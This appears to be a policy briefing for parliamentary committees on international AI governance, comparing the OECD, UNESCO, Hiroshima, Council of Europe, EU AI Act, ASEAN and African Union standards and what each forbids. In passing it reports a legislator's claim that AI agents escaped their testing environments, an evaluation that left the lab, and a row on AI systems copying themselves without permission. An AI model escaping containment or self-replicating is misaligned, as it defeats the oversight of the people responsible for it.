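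The result depends on how governments judge the danger. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently appears to be little scope for a moratorium, and in their model the pressure to race is greatest when the two countries are nearly level. They argue that concern is rising, citing open letters from researchers and a finding that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and commissioned some of the polling. A larger problem is that polls measure public opinion, while the model requires heads of government to fear a catastrophe more than defeat, and Trump's speech is evidence that at least one of them does not.

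Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that AI companies were not locked in a race that prevented them from slowing down. But ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week since they first called for slower development.

### Objections to international control in principle

A government may also refuse a common limit because it does not want any international body to have authority over AI. The United States takes this position. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Borenstein reports. At the Security Council the next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

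The administration had already offered an alternative in June 2026, when Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, announced a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit in Washington, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", and recommended partnerships among free-market economies.

China's stated position is nearly the opposite. Fu Cong called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries. 尚 and 谭 report that China also calls for states to align their rules and technical standards and soon build a global framework with broad support.

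China can support a framework without supporting a limit on frontier models. In the same speech, Fu encouraged open-source development, although open-weight models are hard to control once released. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that in November he told the Council that states should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers. China could also use that argument against American restrictions on technology exports. A committee that hears China cited as a supporter of global rules should ask which rule China has offered to accept.

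The United States also objects to giving authority to an international body, but it evidently accepts strong national controls and some bargains with a rival. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American AI models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US Treasury secretary said that the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents affecting national security (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

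American opposition does not fully explain the lack of agreement, because other governments could agree without the United States. In the opinion piece *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) calls the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting faster development without government ground rules. Yet the states that signed the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration, which include neither the United States nor China, did not set a threshold either. They may have thought a limit pointless without the two leading AI powers, but they could still have bound themselves and the companies on their own territory.

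### Tests that give different answers

A limit on capability needs a test, and two reasonable tests of the same model can give opposite results. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100 on average. A laboratory that asks once will almost certainly record a refusal. If each attempt is independent, a laboratory that asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer:

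1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The choice of task also matters. Imagine a treaty that bans any model able to double novices' success at a dangerous laboratory procedure. Suppose a model raises their success from 20% to 50% in a written planning exercise, but only from 5% to 6% in the laboratory. The model would be banned under the written test but allowed under the practical one. Negotiators would have to decide which result counts, and a government with a large AI industry might prefer the test that its companies' models pass.

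Even a reliable test result may not show how much harm to expect. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* gives the example of cyberattacks. Experts may know that advanced AI can help with certain tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy.

Governments have nevertheless agreed on limits while the science was incomplete, the best-known example being the international threshold of 1.5 °C for global warming. The comparison is imperfect because climate negotiators could use a single quantity, temperature, and AI has no equivalent. But some AI limits do not require a capability score. For example, to forbid a machine from making the final decision to kill, a government has to define the prohibited use and check military procedures.

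Immature tests are also a poor excuse for missing the Seoul deadline, because governments only had to make proposals by then. They could have proposed several candidate tests and invited laboratories to compare them.

### Different forums and unequal influence

No single forum is responsible for setting limits on AI. In October 2026, Jozef Síkela, a European commissioner, named six existing forums: the G7, the G20, the UN's AI summits, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026). China has promoted another, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu Cong described as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Each forum has its own members, so a definition accepted in one has no standing in the others, and officials may have to negotiate it again.

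Many lower-income countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America (the Global South) are absent from the smaller groups. Sierra Leone was the only African signatory of the Paris Declaration. A government that had no part in writing a limit has less reason to enforce it, especially if it suspects that richer countries want to keep the technology for themselves. Fu appealed to this suspicion when he said that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Lists of signatories are indirect evidence of who took part in the writing, because they do not show who drafted a text or whose objections changed it.

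The variety of forums may result from disagreement as much as cause it. Governments that cannot persuade everyone often turn to those that already agree with them. The UN, which includes nearly every state, has not produced a limit either. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of the global discussion but still had a part in it, according to Borenstein and Peltz.

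Wider membership would not necessarily weaken the rules. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned the Security Council not to let "the cost of today's hesitation" become a catastrophe, ABC News reports. He cautioned against too much regulation as well as too little. Committees in countries outside the main groups can ask whether their government requested a seat, submitted comments on a draft or was consulted only after the text was finished.

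### The case for letting rules differ

Some disagreement may be useful, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work best. If one country requires tests before release, another relies on compensation claims in court and a third uses a voluntary code, legislators can compare the results after a few years. A single world rule would prevent that comparison. It would also be harder to correct, because changing a treaty usually requires the consent of many governments, while a parliament can amend its own law.

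Better algorithms could soon make a treaty limit on compute, expressed in FLOP, out of date, which shows the danger of fixing a rule too early. Some early rules might even make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe. But if the second-placed country keeps racing, the ceiling raises the chance worldwide, because it slows the leader late in the process, when its rival can draw level with a highly capable system. The scenario is again invented, but it is a good reason to try a rule, study its effects and keep the power to repeal it.

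Differences between countries can also reflect legitimate choices. A country with few doctors may accept more errors from a medical AI system than a country with many, because its patients would often get no diagnosis otherwise. A common threshold for such a system would impose one country's balance of benefit and risk on the other.

The objection to trial and error is that it works only when people can survive the error and undo it. A public body can withdraw a faulty system for ranking job applicants and compensate those it treated unfairly, but nobody can recall an engineered pathogen after it has spread. Borenstein reports that the UN's scientific panel has warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm from AI.

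A country's experiment can also endanger people who had no vote on it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the Security Council that it faced a threat that "none can contain alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Suppose that 20 countries each follow a different policy, and that each policy carries an independent 1% chance a year of a disaster that spreads everywhere. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is about 18%:

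1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Each government might find its own 1% tolerable although none would have chosen 18%.

Waiting for conclusive evidence is also risky. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* points out that such evidence may arrive too late to prevent harm. Meanwhile, the number of people exposed keeps growing. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

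The risk of irreversible harm is a strong argument for common rules on pandemics and loss of control, but not on hiring software or medical advice. It also doesn't settle where a limit should be. In Gan's model, slower development gives safety researchers more time, but it also means people live longer with each dangerous generation of systems. A sensible division would be a common minimum for irreversible harms, with national variation elsewhere.

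That variation counts as an experiment only if somebody records the results. When a minister defends a national approach on these grounds, a committee can ask who is collecting the evidence, which countries they are comparing, and what finding would lead the government to change the rule.

### The same split inside the European Parliament

The European Union has a binding AI law, but its legislators disagree about what to do next. The European Parliament debated global AI governance in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026. Soares reports that members broadly supported international cooperation, including with the United States and China, and that several compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons. They were divided on how to bring it about, and on whether stricter safety rules or a stronger European AI industry should come first.

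Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" modelled on arms control. He wanted binding rules that would cover both the United States and China and build on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, rejected self-regulation by companies and proposed a global forum of the major technological powers. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to a published warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

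Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet". She said they were demanding more regulation while European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors, and that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. Lagodinsky answered that AI agents had escaped their testing environments and that systems were becoming better at hacking.

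The members did not divide neatly between left and right. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed some of the strictest measures that day: international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, mandatory tests before AI systems enter the market, incident reporting, and liability for harm. Earlier that month the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had backed a proposal for an AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation.

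Members also pressed the European Commission over the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law it had withdrawn. They argued that the law would have helped people seek compensation for harm caused by AI. Síkela replied that the Commission had supported it but that the Council, where national governments sit, had shown "a big reluctance". National parliaments in the EU can ask their own ministers what position they took in the Council and why.

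### Where better science would help

Better science would help most with the measurement problem. Laboratories can compare and repeat tests to find out which results best predict real-world harm. That would remove one common reason for delay, but governments would still have to choose the level at which to stop a model.

Cheaper and faster inspections would only partly solve the problem of competition. They could make an agreement last longer. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation sustainable for about 32 months instead of about 19. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, which is nearly twice as long. Inspection technology also cannot work unless governments make the political decision to admit inspectors.

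The remaining disagreements are political from the start. Evidence of harm may help governments judge whether limits on uses or on capabilities are more urgent, but they would still have to bargain over which to put first. Experiments cannot settle whether the United States should accept an international authority or how much influence wealthy states should give poorer ones.

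## Sorting the international standards by what they oblige a government to do

Governments have accepted several international standards on AI, even though they cannot agree on a limit. A committee can work out which standards apply to its country without technical help by asking, in order, whether the country has joined, whether the text is binding, whom it covers, what it exempts and when its duties start. A committee that goes straight to the content may spend a hearing on a treaty that its country has signed but doesn't yet have to follow.

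Seven standards illustrate the method:

- the OECD AI Principles, part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which governments revised in 2023 and 2024
- UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021
- the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 group of large advanced economies issued in October 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI
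- the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024
- the EU AI Act of June 2024
- the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), from February 2024
- the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, from July 2024

### Has the country joined?

A state can belong to an organisation without accepting its AI standard. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has 46 member states, but only 15 have individually signed its AI convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Five non-members (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) have also signed, bringing the total to 20 states.

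None of the EU's 27 member states is on the list of signatories, because the EU itself signed. It ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states, so the convention is relevant to a Polish committee even though Poland is not on the list.

The OECD principles are open to non-members too. By December 2023, all 38 members and eight other states, including Egypt, had become adherents, the OECD's word for governments that accept the recommendation (OECD, 2024). Later totals conflict. The OECD overview of the principles gives 47 adherents, but Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) describes Saudi Arabia as one of ten non-members to have joined, which would make at least 48. A committee should check the list of adherents for its own country and ignore the total.

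Membership of the Global Partnership on AI or the G20 gives a government a political connection to the OECD principles, but does not show that it formally adhered to the recommendation. A committee still has to check that for its own government. The Global Partnership, which works with the OECD to put the principles into practice, has 46 members, including India and Senegal, according to the OECD. In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD text.

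UNESCO's recommendations apply to a state because it is a member. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the General Conference of member states can adopt a recommendation by majority vote, and states do not ratify it afterwards. All 193 member states adopted the AI recommendation, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The United States was not among them, having withdrawn in 2017 and rejoined only in 2023.

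The United States is now leaving UNESCO again. State Department spokesperson Bruce announced the decision on 22 July 2025 (*The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural*, 2025). Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so the United States remains a full member until 31 December 2026 (South Asian Herald, *United States to withdraw from UNESCO by end of 2026*).

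The departure has little legal effect on AI policy because the recommendation is voluntary. From January 2027 the United States will have no vote on any revision, though it will still owe any unpaid contributions. UNESCO will lose a member that supplied about 8% of its budget, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said that other donors had offset the decline in American money. Other countries' commitments stay the same, so their ministers cannot cite the American withdrawal as a reason to drop the recommendation.

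The remaining standards need less checking. The EU AI Act applies automatically in all 27 member states. ASEAN's ministers endorsed the guide for the whole organisation, which now has 11 members, and the African Union's Executive Council endorsed the strategy for its 55. The Hiroshima code comes from the G7 countries and the EU. Other governments can support it, but companies decide whether to follow it.

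### Is the text binding?

Only the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act are binding. OECD decisions bind every member that did not abstain, but OECD recommendations are non-binding political commitments, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best" to implement them. UNESCO asks its members to apply its ethics recommendation "on a voluntary basis", including by passing laws where necessary. The Hiroshima code, the ASEAN guide and the African Union strategy are also non-binding.

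A treaty binds a country only once the country ratifies it, which means formally consenting to be bound. Signing normally shows that a government intends to join, and until ratification a signatory only has to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. The UK, Japan and the United States have signed the Council of Europe convention but not ratified it. The Biden administration signed for the United States, so the signature is weak evidence of what the current government, which rejects global control of AI, would accept.

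The UNESCO recommendation is unusual because UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, gives member states two procedural duties. Each state must submit a new recommendation to its "competent authorities" within a year of the close of the session that adopted it, and must report on what it has done. These duties apply however a state voted, as explained on CILJ, the website of the *Cambridge International Law Journal*. The session that adopted the AI recommendation closed on 24 November 2021, so governments had until 24 November 2022 to submit it.

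A committee can therefore ask when its government submitted the recommendation and to which authority. The constitution does not require that authority to be parliament, so a government may have sent the text only to a ministry. But if it sent the text to nobody, it missed a binding deadline, even though the recommendation itself is voluntary.

How much a standard obliges a government to do also depends on its verbs. The OECD text says governments "should consider" long-term public investment in AI research, so a government that considered the idea and rejected it has complied. The same text asks governments to take steps to ensure a fair transition for workers as AI spreads, and a government that has taken none has not complied.

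### Whom does the text cover?

UNESCO's recommendation addresses governments as both users and regulators of AI. If an interior ministry uses AI to sort visa applications while the finance ministry drafts rules for AI in banks, the recommendation covers both ministries. A committee that asked only about new laws would therefore miss the visa system.

The first section of the OECD recommendation contains five principles, which adherents agree to promote and implement. It also calls on all "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in building or running AI systems, to follow them. The second section asks governments to act on research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. Companies have not adhered to the recommendation, so a committee cannot accuse one of breaking an OECD promise, but it can ask what the government did to make the principles effective.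 According to JD Supra's legal tracker *AI Watch*, it is unclear whether urging governments to act will be enough to stop national rules from diverging.

The Hiroshima code applies to developers of advanced AI systems. A government cannot break it unless it builds such systems itself, but a parliament in a G7 country can ask how the government encourages companies to follow it. The ASEAN guide is mainly for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI, but it also makes some recommendations for governments. The African Union strategy is mainly for governments and the Union's own institutions.

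The EU AI Act creates duties for companies and public bodies, including some outside the EU. It covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results for use there. A firm in Nairobi that uses AI to rank job applicants for a French employer may therefore have duties under the Act, although Kenya's parliament had no part in making it.

The Council of Europe convention always covers public authorities and private companies acting for them. For other private companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

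The Dutch Treaty Database records declarations from the EU, Norway and Ukraine. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will apply them by enforcing its AI Act, possibly with help from other EU laws. Ukraine chose other measures.

The choice affects what a committee can check. Suppose a private recruitment agency uses AI to reject job applicants. Once the convention is in force for Norway, a committee there could compare the agency's conduct with the convention's own principles. A Ukrainian committee would first have to find out which measures its government considers appropriate. The UK has made no declaration, so committee members there can still ask ministers which option they intend to choose before the government ratifies.

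### What does the text exempt?

National security is the most important exemption in both binding instruments. A state does not have to apply the Council of Europe convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company.

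The word "exclusively" limits this exemption. The EU Act does not apply to a facial recognition system that an intelligence service buys to track foreign agents, for example, but it does apply if the police then start using the system to look for shoplifters. A committee that is given "national security" as an answer should therefore ask who else uses the system, and for what.

These exemptions cover many of the areas where experts fear extreme harm, such as offensive cyber operations and the command of nuclear weapons. Other laws still apply in those areas, including human rights treaties and the laws of war. A committee without access to secret material may have to leave such questions to the body that oversees the intelligence services.

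Both instruments also exempt research on systems that are not yet available for use. However, the convention still covers tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the EU Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Neither text expressly addresses an evaluation that leaves the laboratory by accident, as in the Hugging Face incident, so it is arguable whether such an evaluation is still exempt.

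The soft-law texts have fewer formal exemptions. The ASEAN guide leaves out military uses, and the UNESCO recommendation covers ethical issues only as far as they fall within the organisation's mandate. The OECD recommendation has no exemption clause, but it qualifies many of its requests with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible and useful", which can have a similar effect to an exemption. If a welfare agency refuses to explain an automated decision on the grounds that an explanation is not feasible, it may still be following the principle. A committee can ask the agency for its technical reasons and ask an independent expert to assess them.

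### When do the duties start?

The Council of Europe convention has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from the organisation's member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database shows only one, from the EU. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

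Even then, the convention enters into force only on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last required ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the wait would end on 10 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May. Until then, no government can be in breach of it. A committee in a signatory state can ask when the government plans to ratify and which laws it would have to change first.

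The EU AI Act is in force, but its duties start in stages. The EU amended it through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, meaning those whose use could seriously affect people's safety or rights. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The first of the postponed duties had been due to begin six days later.

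| Date | What starts under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A prohibition added by the 2026 amendment |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
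| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

A committee should check whether a duty was in force when the conduct took place. If an employer's software unfairly rejects applicants in March 2027, the employer cannot have broken the high-risk rules on hiring, because they will not yet apply, although discrimination and data protection law already do. Systems already on the market when the new rules start will also be largely exempt until their design changes significantly.

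The postponement also weakens the EU's position under the Council of Europe convention. In May 2026 the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. About ten weeks later it delayed some of the Act's main duties. If the convention enters into force in the first half of 2027, the EU will have to rely for several months on the parts of the Act that already apply and on its other laws.

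Soft law has no legal starting date, but its text can change. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023 and revised its AI principles more widely on 3 May 2024. The 2024 revision stated more clearly that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It would be unfair to judge a decision from 2022 by that wording. The responsible OECD committee must report on implementation within five years of the revision, by May 2029.

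The African Union's strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, so a parliament can already ask what its government did in the first two years. The 2024 ASEAN guide covers traditional AI, and ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI in 2025. The Hiroshima code has applied since October 2023 to companies that choose to follow it, and since February 2025 they have been able to report how they follow it through an OECD framework.

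The table puts the answers together as of early December 2026.

| Standard | Who has accepted it | Force | Whom it covers | Main exemptions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | All 38 OECD members and other adherents | Soft law | Governments, with a call to all AI actors | None, but flexible wording | 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 |
| UNESCO recommendation | UNESCO's member states; the United States leaves on 31 December 2026 | Soft law, with binding duties to submit it and report | Governments as users and regulators, with guidance for others | Matters outside UNESCO's mandate | November 2021 |
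| Hiroshima code | The G7 and the EU | Soft law | Developers of advanced AI | None | October 2023 |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Binding once in force | Public authorities; private companies by either of two routes | National security, defence, most research before release | Not in force |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states | Binding | Companies and public bodies, including some outside the EU | Military, defence and national security; most research before release | In stages, 2025 to 2028 |
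| ASEAN guide | 11 ASEAN states | Soft law | Mainly organisations that build or use AI | Military uses | February 2024 |
| African Union strategy | 55 African Union states | Soft law | Mainly governments and African Union bodies | None | 2025 to 2030 |

### Promises that parliament never examined

Five of the seven standards are soft law. Parliament usually considers a treaty before the government accepts it, but in most countries a government can accept soft law without asking parliament. Members may therefore have to check whether the government kept a promise they never saw or approved.

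Under the UK's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a minister must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, along with a memorandum explaining the treaty and the reasons for joining it. The 21 sitting days usually take at least five weeks. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the minister can give reasons for going ahead, and another 21 sitting days begin. The Commons can object again each time, so in theory it can block a treaty indefinitely. The House of Lords can also object, but it has no power to block ratification.

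The Act does not guarantee a debate or a vote, and it covers only agreements that are binding under international law. So the UK will have to lay the Council of Europe convention before Parliament if it decides to ratify. The UK did not have to do this for the OECD principles, the UNESCO recommendation, the Hiroshima code or the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

A government can sometimes choose whether to make an international agreement binding. In April 2022 the UK made its asylum arrangement with Rwanda in a non-binding memorandum of understanding, so the 2010 Act did not apply and Parliament had no formal role. In December 2023 the UK replaced the memorandum with a treaty on much the same subject, which it had to lay before Parliament.

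The Netherlands gives its parliament more power over treaties. Under Article 91 of the Dutch constitution, a treaty cannot bind the country without parliament's prior approval, apart from exceptions set by law. Parliament approves a treaty tacitly if nobody objects within 30 days of receiving it, but one-fifth of the members of either house (30 of 150 in the lower house) can demand explicit approval. In the UK, a minority of that size can ask for a debate but cannot force a decision.

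But the two countries are alike on soft law, because the Dutch rule also covers only treaties. Even the Council of Europe convention largely bypassed the Dutch procedure. The EU concluded it, so EU law required the European Parliament's consent rather than the Dutch parliament's. The Dutch parliament could influence the decision mainly through the minister who represented the country in the Council of the EU.

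There is a reasonable case for leaving soft law out of these procedures. The OECD updated its recommendation twice in less than six months, which would have been difficult if more than 40 parliaments had needed to approve each change. Governments may also promise more when they know a court cannot enforce the text. And approval gives parliament only limited control, since members can normally accept or reject a treaty but not rewrite it.

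But soft law can shape national policy for years, and without a memorandum members may not know how the government understands its promise. Publishing one would take little work and would not slow negotiations. A committee can ask for it even years after the government accepted the text. It should ask what the government thinks it promised, which department is responsible, and what has changed as a result. If the government says nothing has changed because existing policy was already sufficient, the committee can ask for the assessment that supports that view.

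### Two countries compared

The Netherlands belongs to the EU, the Council of Europe, the OECD and UNESCO. Country B is an invented African state that belongs to UNESCO and the African Union but has joined none of the other bodies or standards. This description does not fit every African state, because Egypt adheres to the OECD principles and Senegal belongs to the Global Partnership on AI.

| Standard | The Netherlands | Country B |
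|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties starting in stages | Does not bind the government, but covers local companies whose systems or results reach the EU market |
| Council of Europe convention | Will bind the country through the EU once in force | Does not apply; the country could join only by invitation after entry into force |
| OECD AI Principles | Political commitment | Does not apply unless the government adheres |
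| UNESCO recommendation | Voluntary, with binding duties to submit it and report | The same |
| Hiroshima code | Not a G7 member, though the EU takes part; Dutch developers may follow it | Local developers may follow it |
| African Union strategy | Does not apply | Political commitment |
| ASEAN guide | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The Dutch parliament has one binding AI law to check compliance against, the EU AI Act, and parts of it already apply. For example, the Act required each member state to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Members of parliament can check whether the government met that deadline and whether the authorities have enough staff. Until December 2027, they can only examine preparations for the high-risk duties.

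Country B is not bound by any international instrument that deals specifically with AI. Its parliamentary committee can still ask whether the government submitted the UNESCO recommendation on time, what it reported, and what it has done under the African Union strategy.

When an AI system wrongly cuts off someone's welfare payments, older and more general treaties may give the committee a stronger basis than either of the AI texts its government has accepted. The UNESCO recommendation does not change states' existing obligations under international law, so any human rights treaties Country B has ratified apply when the government uses AI. If the country has joined the African Union's Malabo Convention on cyber security and personal data, in force since 2023, it also has binding duties on data protection, including a rule on decisions made solely by automated processing.

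## Comparing what each standard forbids

Once a committee knows which standards apply to its country, it can compare what they forbid. A crosswalk suits this task, with one row for each practice, one column for each standard, and one of four answers in each cell:

- "forbidden" if the text bans the practice, with or without exceptions
- "discouraged" if the text advises against the practice or names it as a danger
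- "left to states" if each government has to decide whether to ban the practice
- "silent" if none of these applies

Each answer needs an article or paragraph number so that anyone can check it. The rows should describe conduct, because two texts can use the same label for different things. If a row is headed "mass surveillance", for example, the clerk has to guess whether cameras at a single railway station count.

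The table below covers four of the international standards and two national texts. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a voluntary document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024. A second edition followed a year later, but the table uses the first edition's section numbers.

| Practice | EU AI Act | UNESCO recommendation | OECD principles | Council of Europe convention | South Korea's AI Basic Act | China's framework |
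|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating people on their conduct over time and treating them worse as a result | Forbidden, Art. 5(1)(c) | Discouraged, para. 26 | Silent | Left to states, Art. 16(4) | Silent | Discouraged, 3.2.4 |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Forbidden with exceptions, Art. 5(1)(h) | Discouraged if it amounts to mass surveillance, para. 26 | Silent | Left to states, Art. 16(4) | Silent | Silent |
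| Making realistic sexual images of a real person without consent | Forbidden, Art. 5(1)(ba) | Silent | Silent | Left to states, Art. 16(4) | Silent | Silent |
| Letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons | Silent; military systems are outside the Act, Art. 2(3) | Discouraged, para. 36 | Silent | Silent; defence is outside the convention, Art. 3(4) | Silent | Silent |
| Helping someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Discouraged, recital 110 | Silent | Silent | Left to states, Art. 16(4) | Silent | Discouraged, 3.2.2 |
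| An AI system copying itself without permission | Discouraged, recital 110 | Silent | Silent | Silent; Art. 16(4) covers only uses | Silent | Discouraged, 3.2.4 |

### The EU's ten prohibitions

The EU AI Act has the longest list of bans. Eight have applied since 2 February 2025, and their full text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU added points (ba) and (bb) to the list in 2026.

| Point in Article 5(1) | What it forbids | Where the ban stops |
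|---|---|---|
| (a) | Covert or deceptive manipulation that leads people into harmful decisions | Open persuasion; harm that is not significant |
| (b) | Exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation in a harmful way | Weaknesses that anyone may have |
| (ba) | Realistic sexual images, video or audio of a real person without consent | Cartoons; suppliers with adequate safeguards |
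| (bb) | Child sexual abuse material | Lawful police work and safety testing; suppliers with adequate safeguards |
| (c) | Social scoring | Assessments for a specific lawful purpose, using relevant data |
| (d) | Predicting from a person's profile or personality alone that they will commit a crime | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts |
| (e) | Building face recognition databases by untargeted collection of images from the internet or security cameras | Targeted collection |
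| (f) | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation | Labelling of lawfully acquired data; some police work |
| (h) | Live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Searches for missing people and certain victims, imminent threats, suspects in serious crimes |

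*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) describes the forbidden practices as those that nobody can use without endangering the EU's fundamental rights and values. However, most of the ten bans have exceptions, and lawyers can dispute the boundaries of all of them.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* show how fine these boundaries can be. A lender that uses AI to target people in desperate financial trouble with predatory loans breaches point (b). A chatbot that exploits loneliness does not breach point (b), because anyone can be lonely, but it may breach point (a). Accidental bias against poorer people is not automatically exploitation, but a company may be in breach if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and does nothing about it.

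The guidelines do not bind courts or regulators. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires an assessment of each individual case. A committee can therefore use the word "forbidden" in a crosswalk to decide where to start asking questions, but a finding that someone broke the law requires the facts of the case.

Point (h) gives national parliaments the most to do. Police can use its exceptions only if national law allows them to, and that law may be stricter than the Act. They also need permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours and delete the data if the request is rejected. National authorities send the European Commission a yearly report on the number of these decisions and their results. Members of parliament can ask for the same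 figures. If a court had approved 398 of 400 requests, for example, they might ask how closely it examined each one.

### The ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent ("nudification") or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million.

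The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets separate rules for suppliers and users. A supplier breaches the ban if it intends its system to make the prohibited material. It also breaches the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and the supplier has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users breach the ban only if they set out to make the material, so generating an image by accident is not a breach.

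Suppose a company sells an image generator for advertising work. If a customer can turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image just by rewording the request, and the company ignores complaints about this, the company is probably in breach. If the company has strong filters and a customer removes them by retraining the model, the customer is in breach but the company probably isn't.

The AI Act has a large gap for private users. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act's duties for users do not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate at home is therefore outside the Act, so a committee concerned about bullying in schools would also need to examine criminal law, which may apply.

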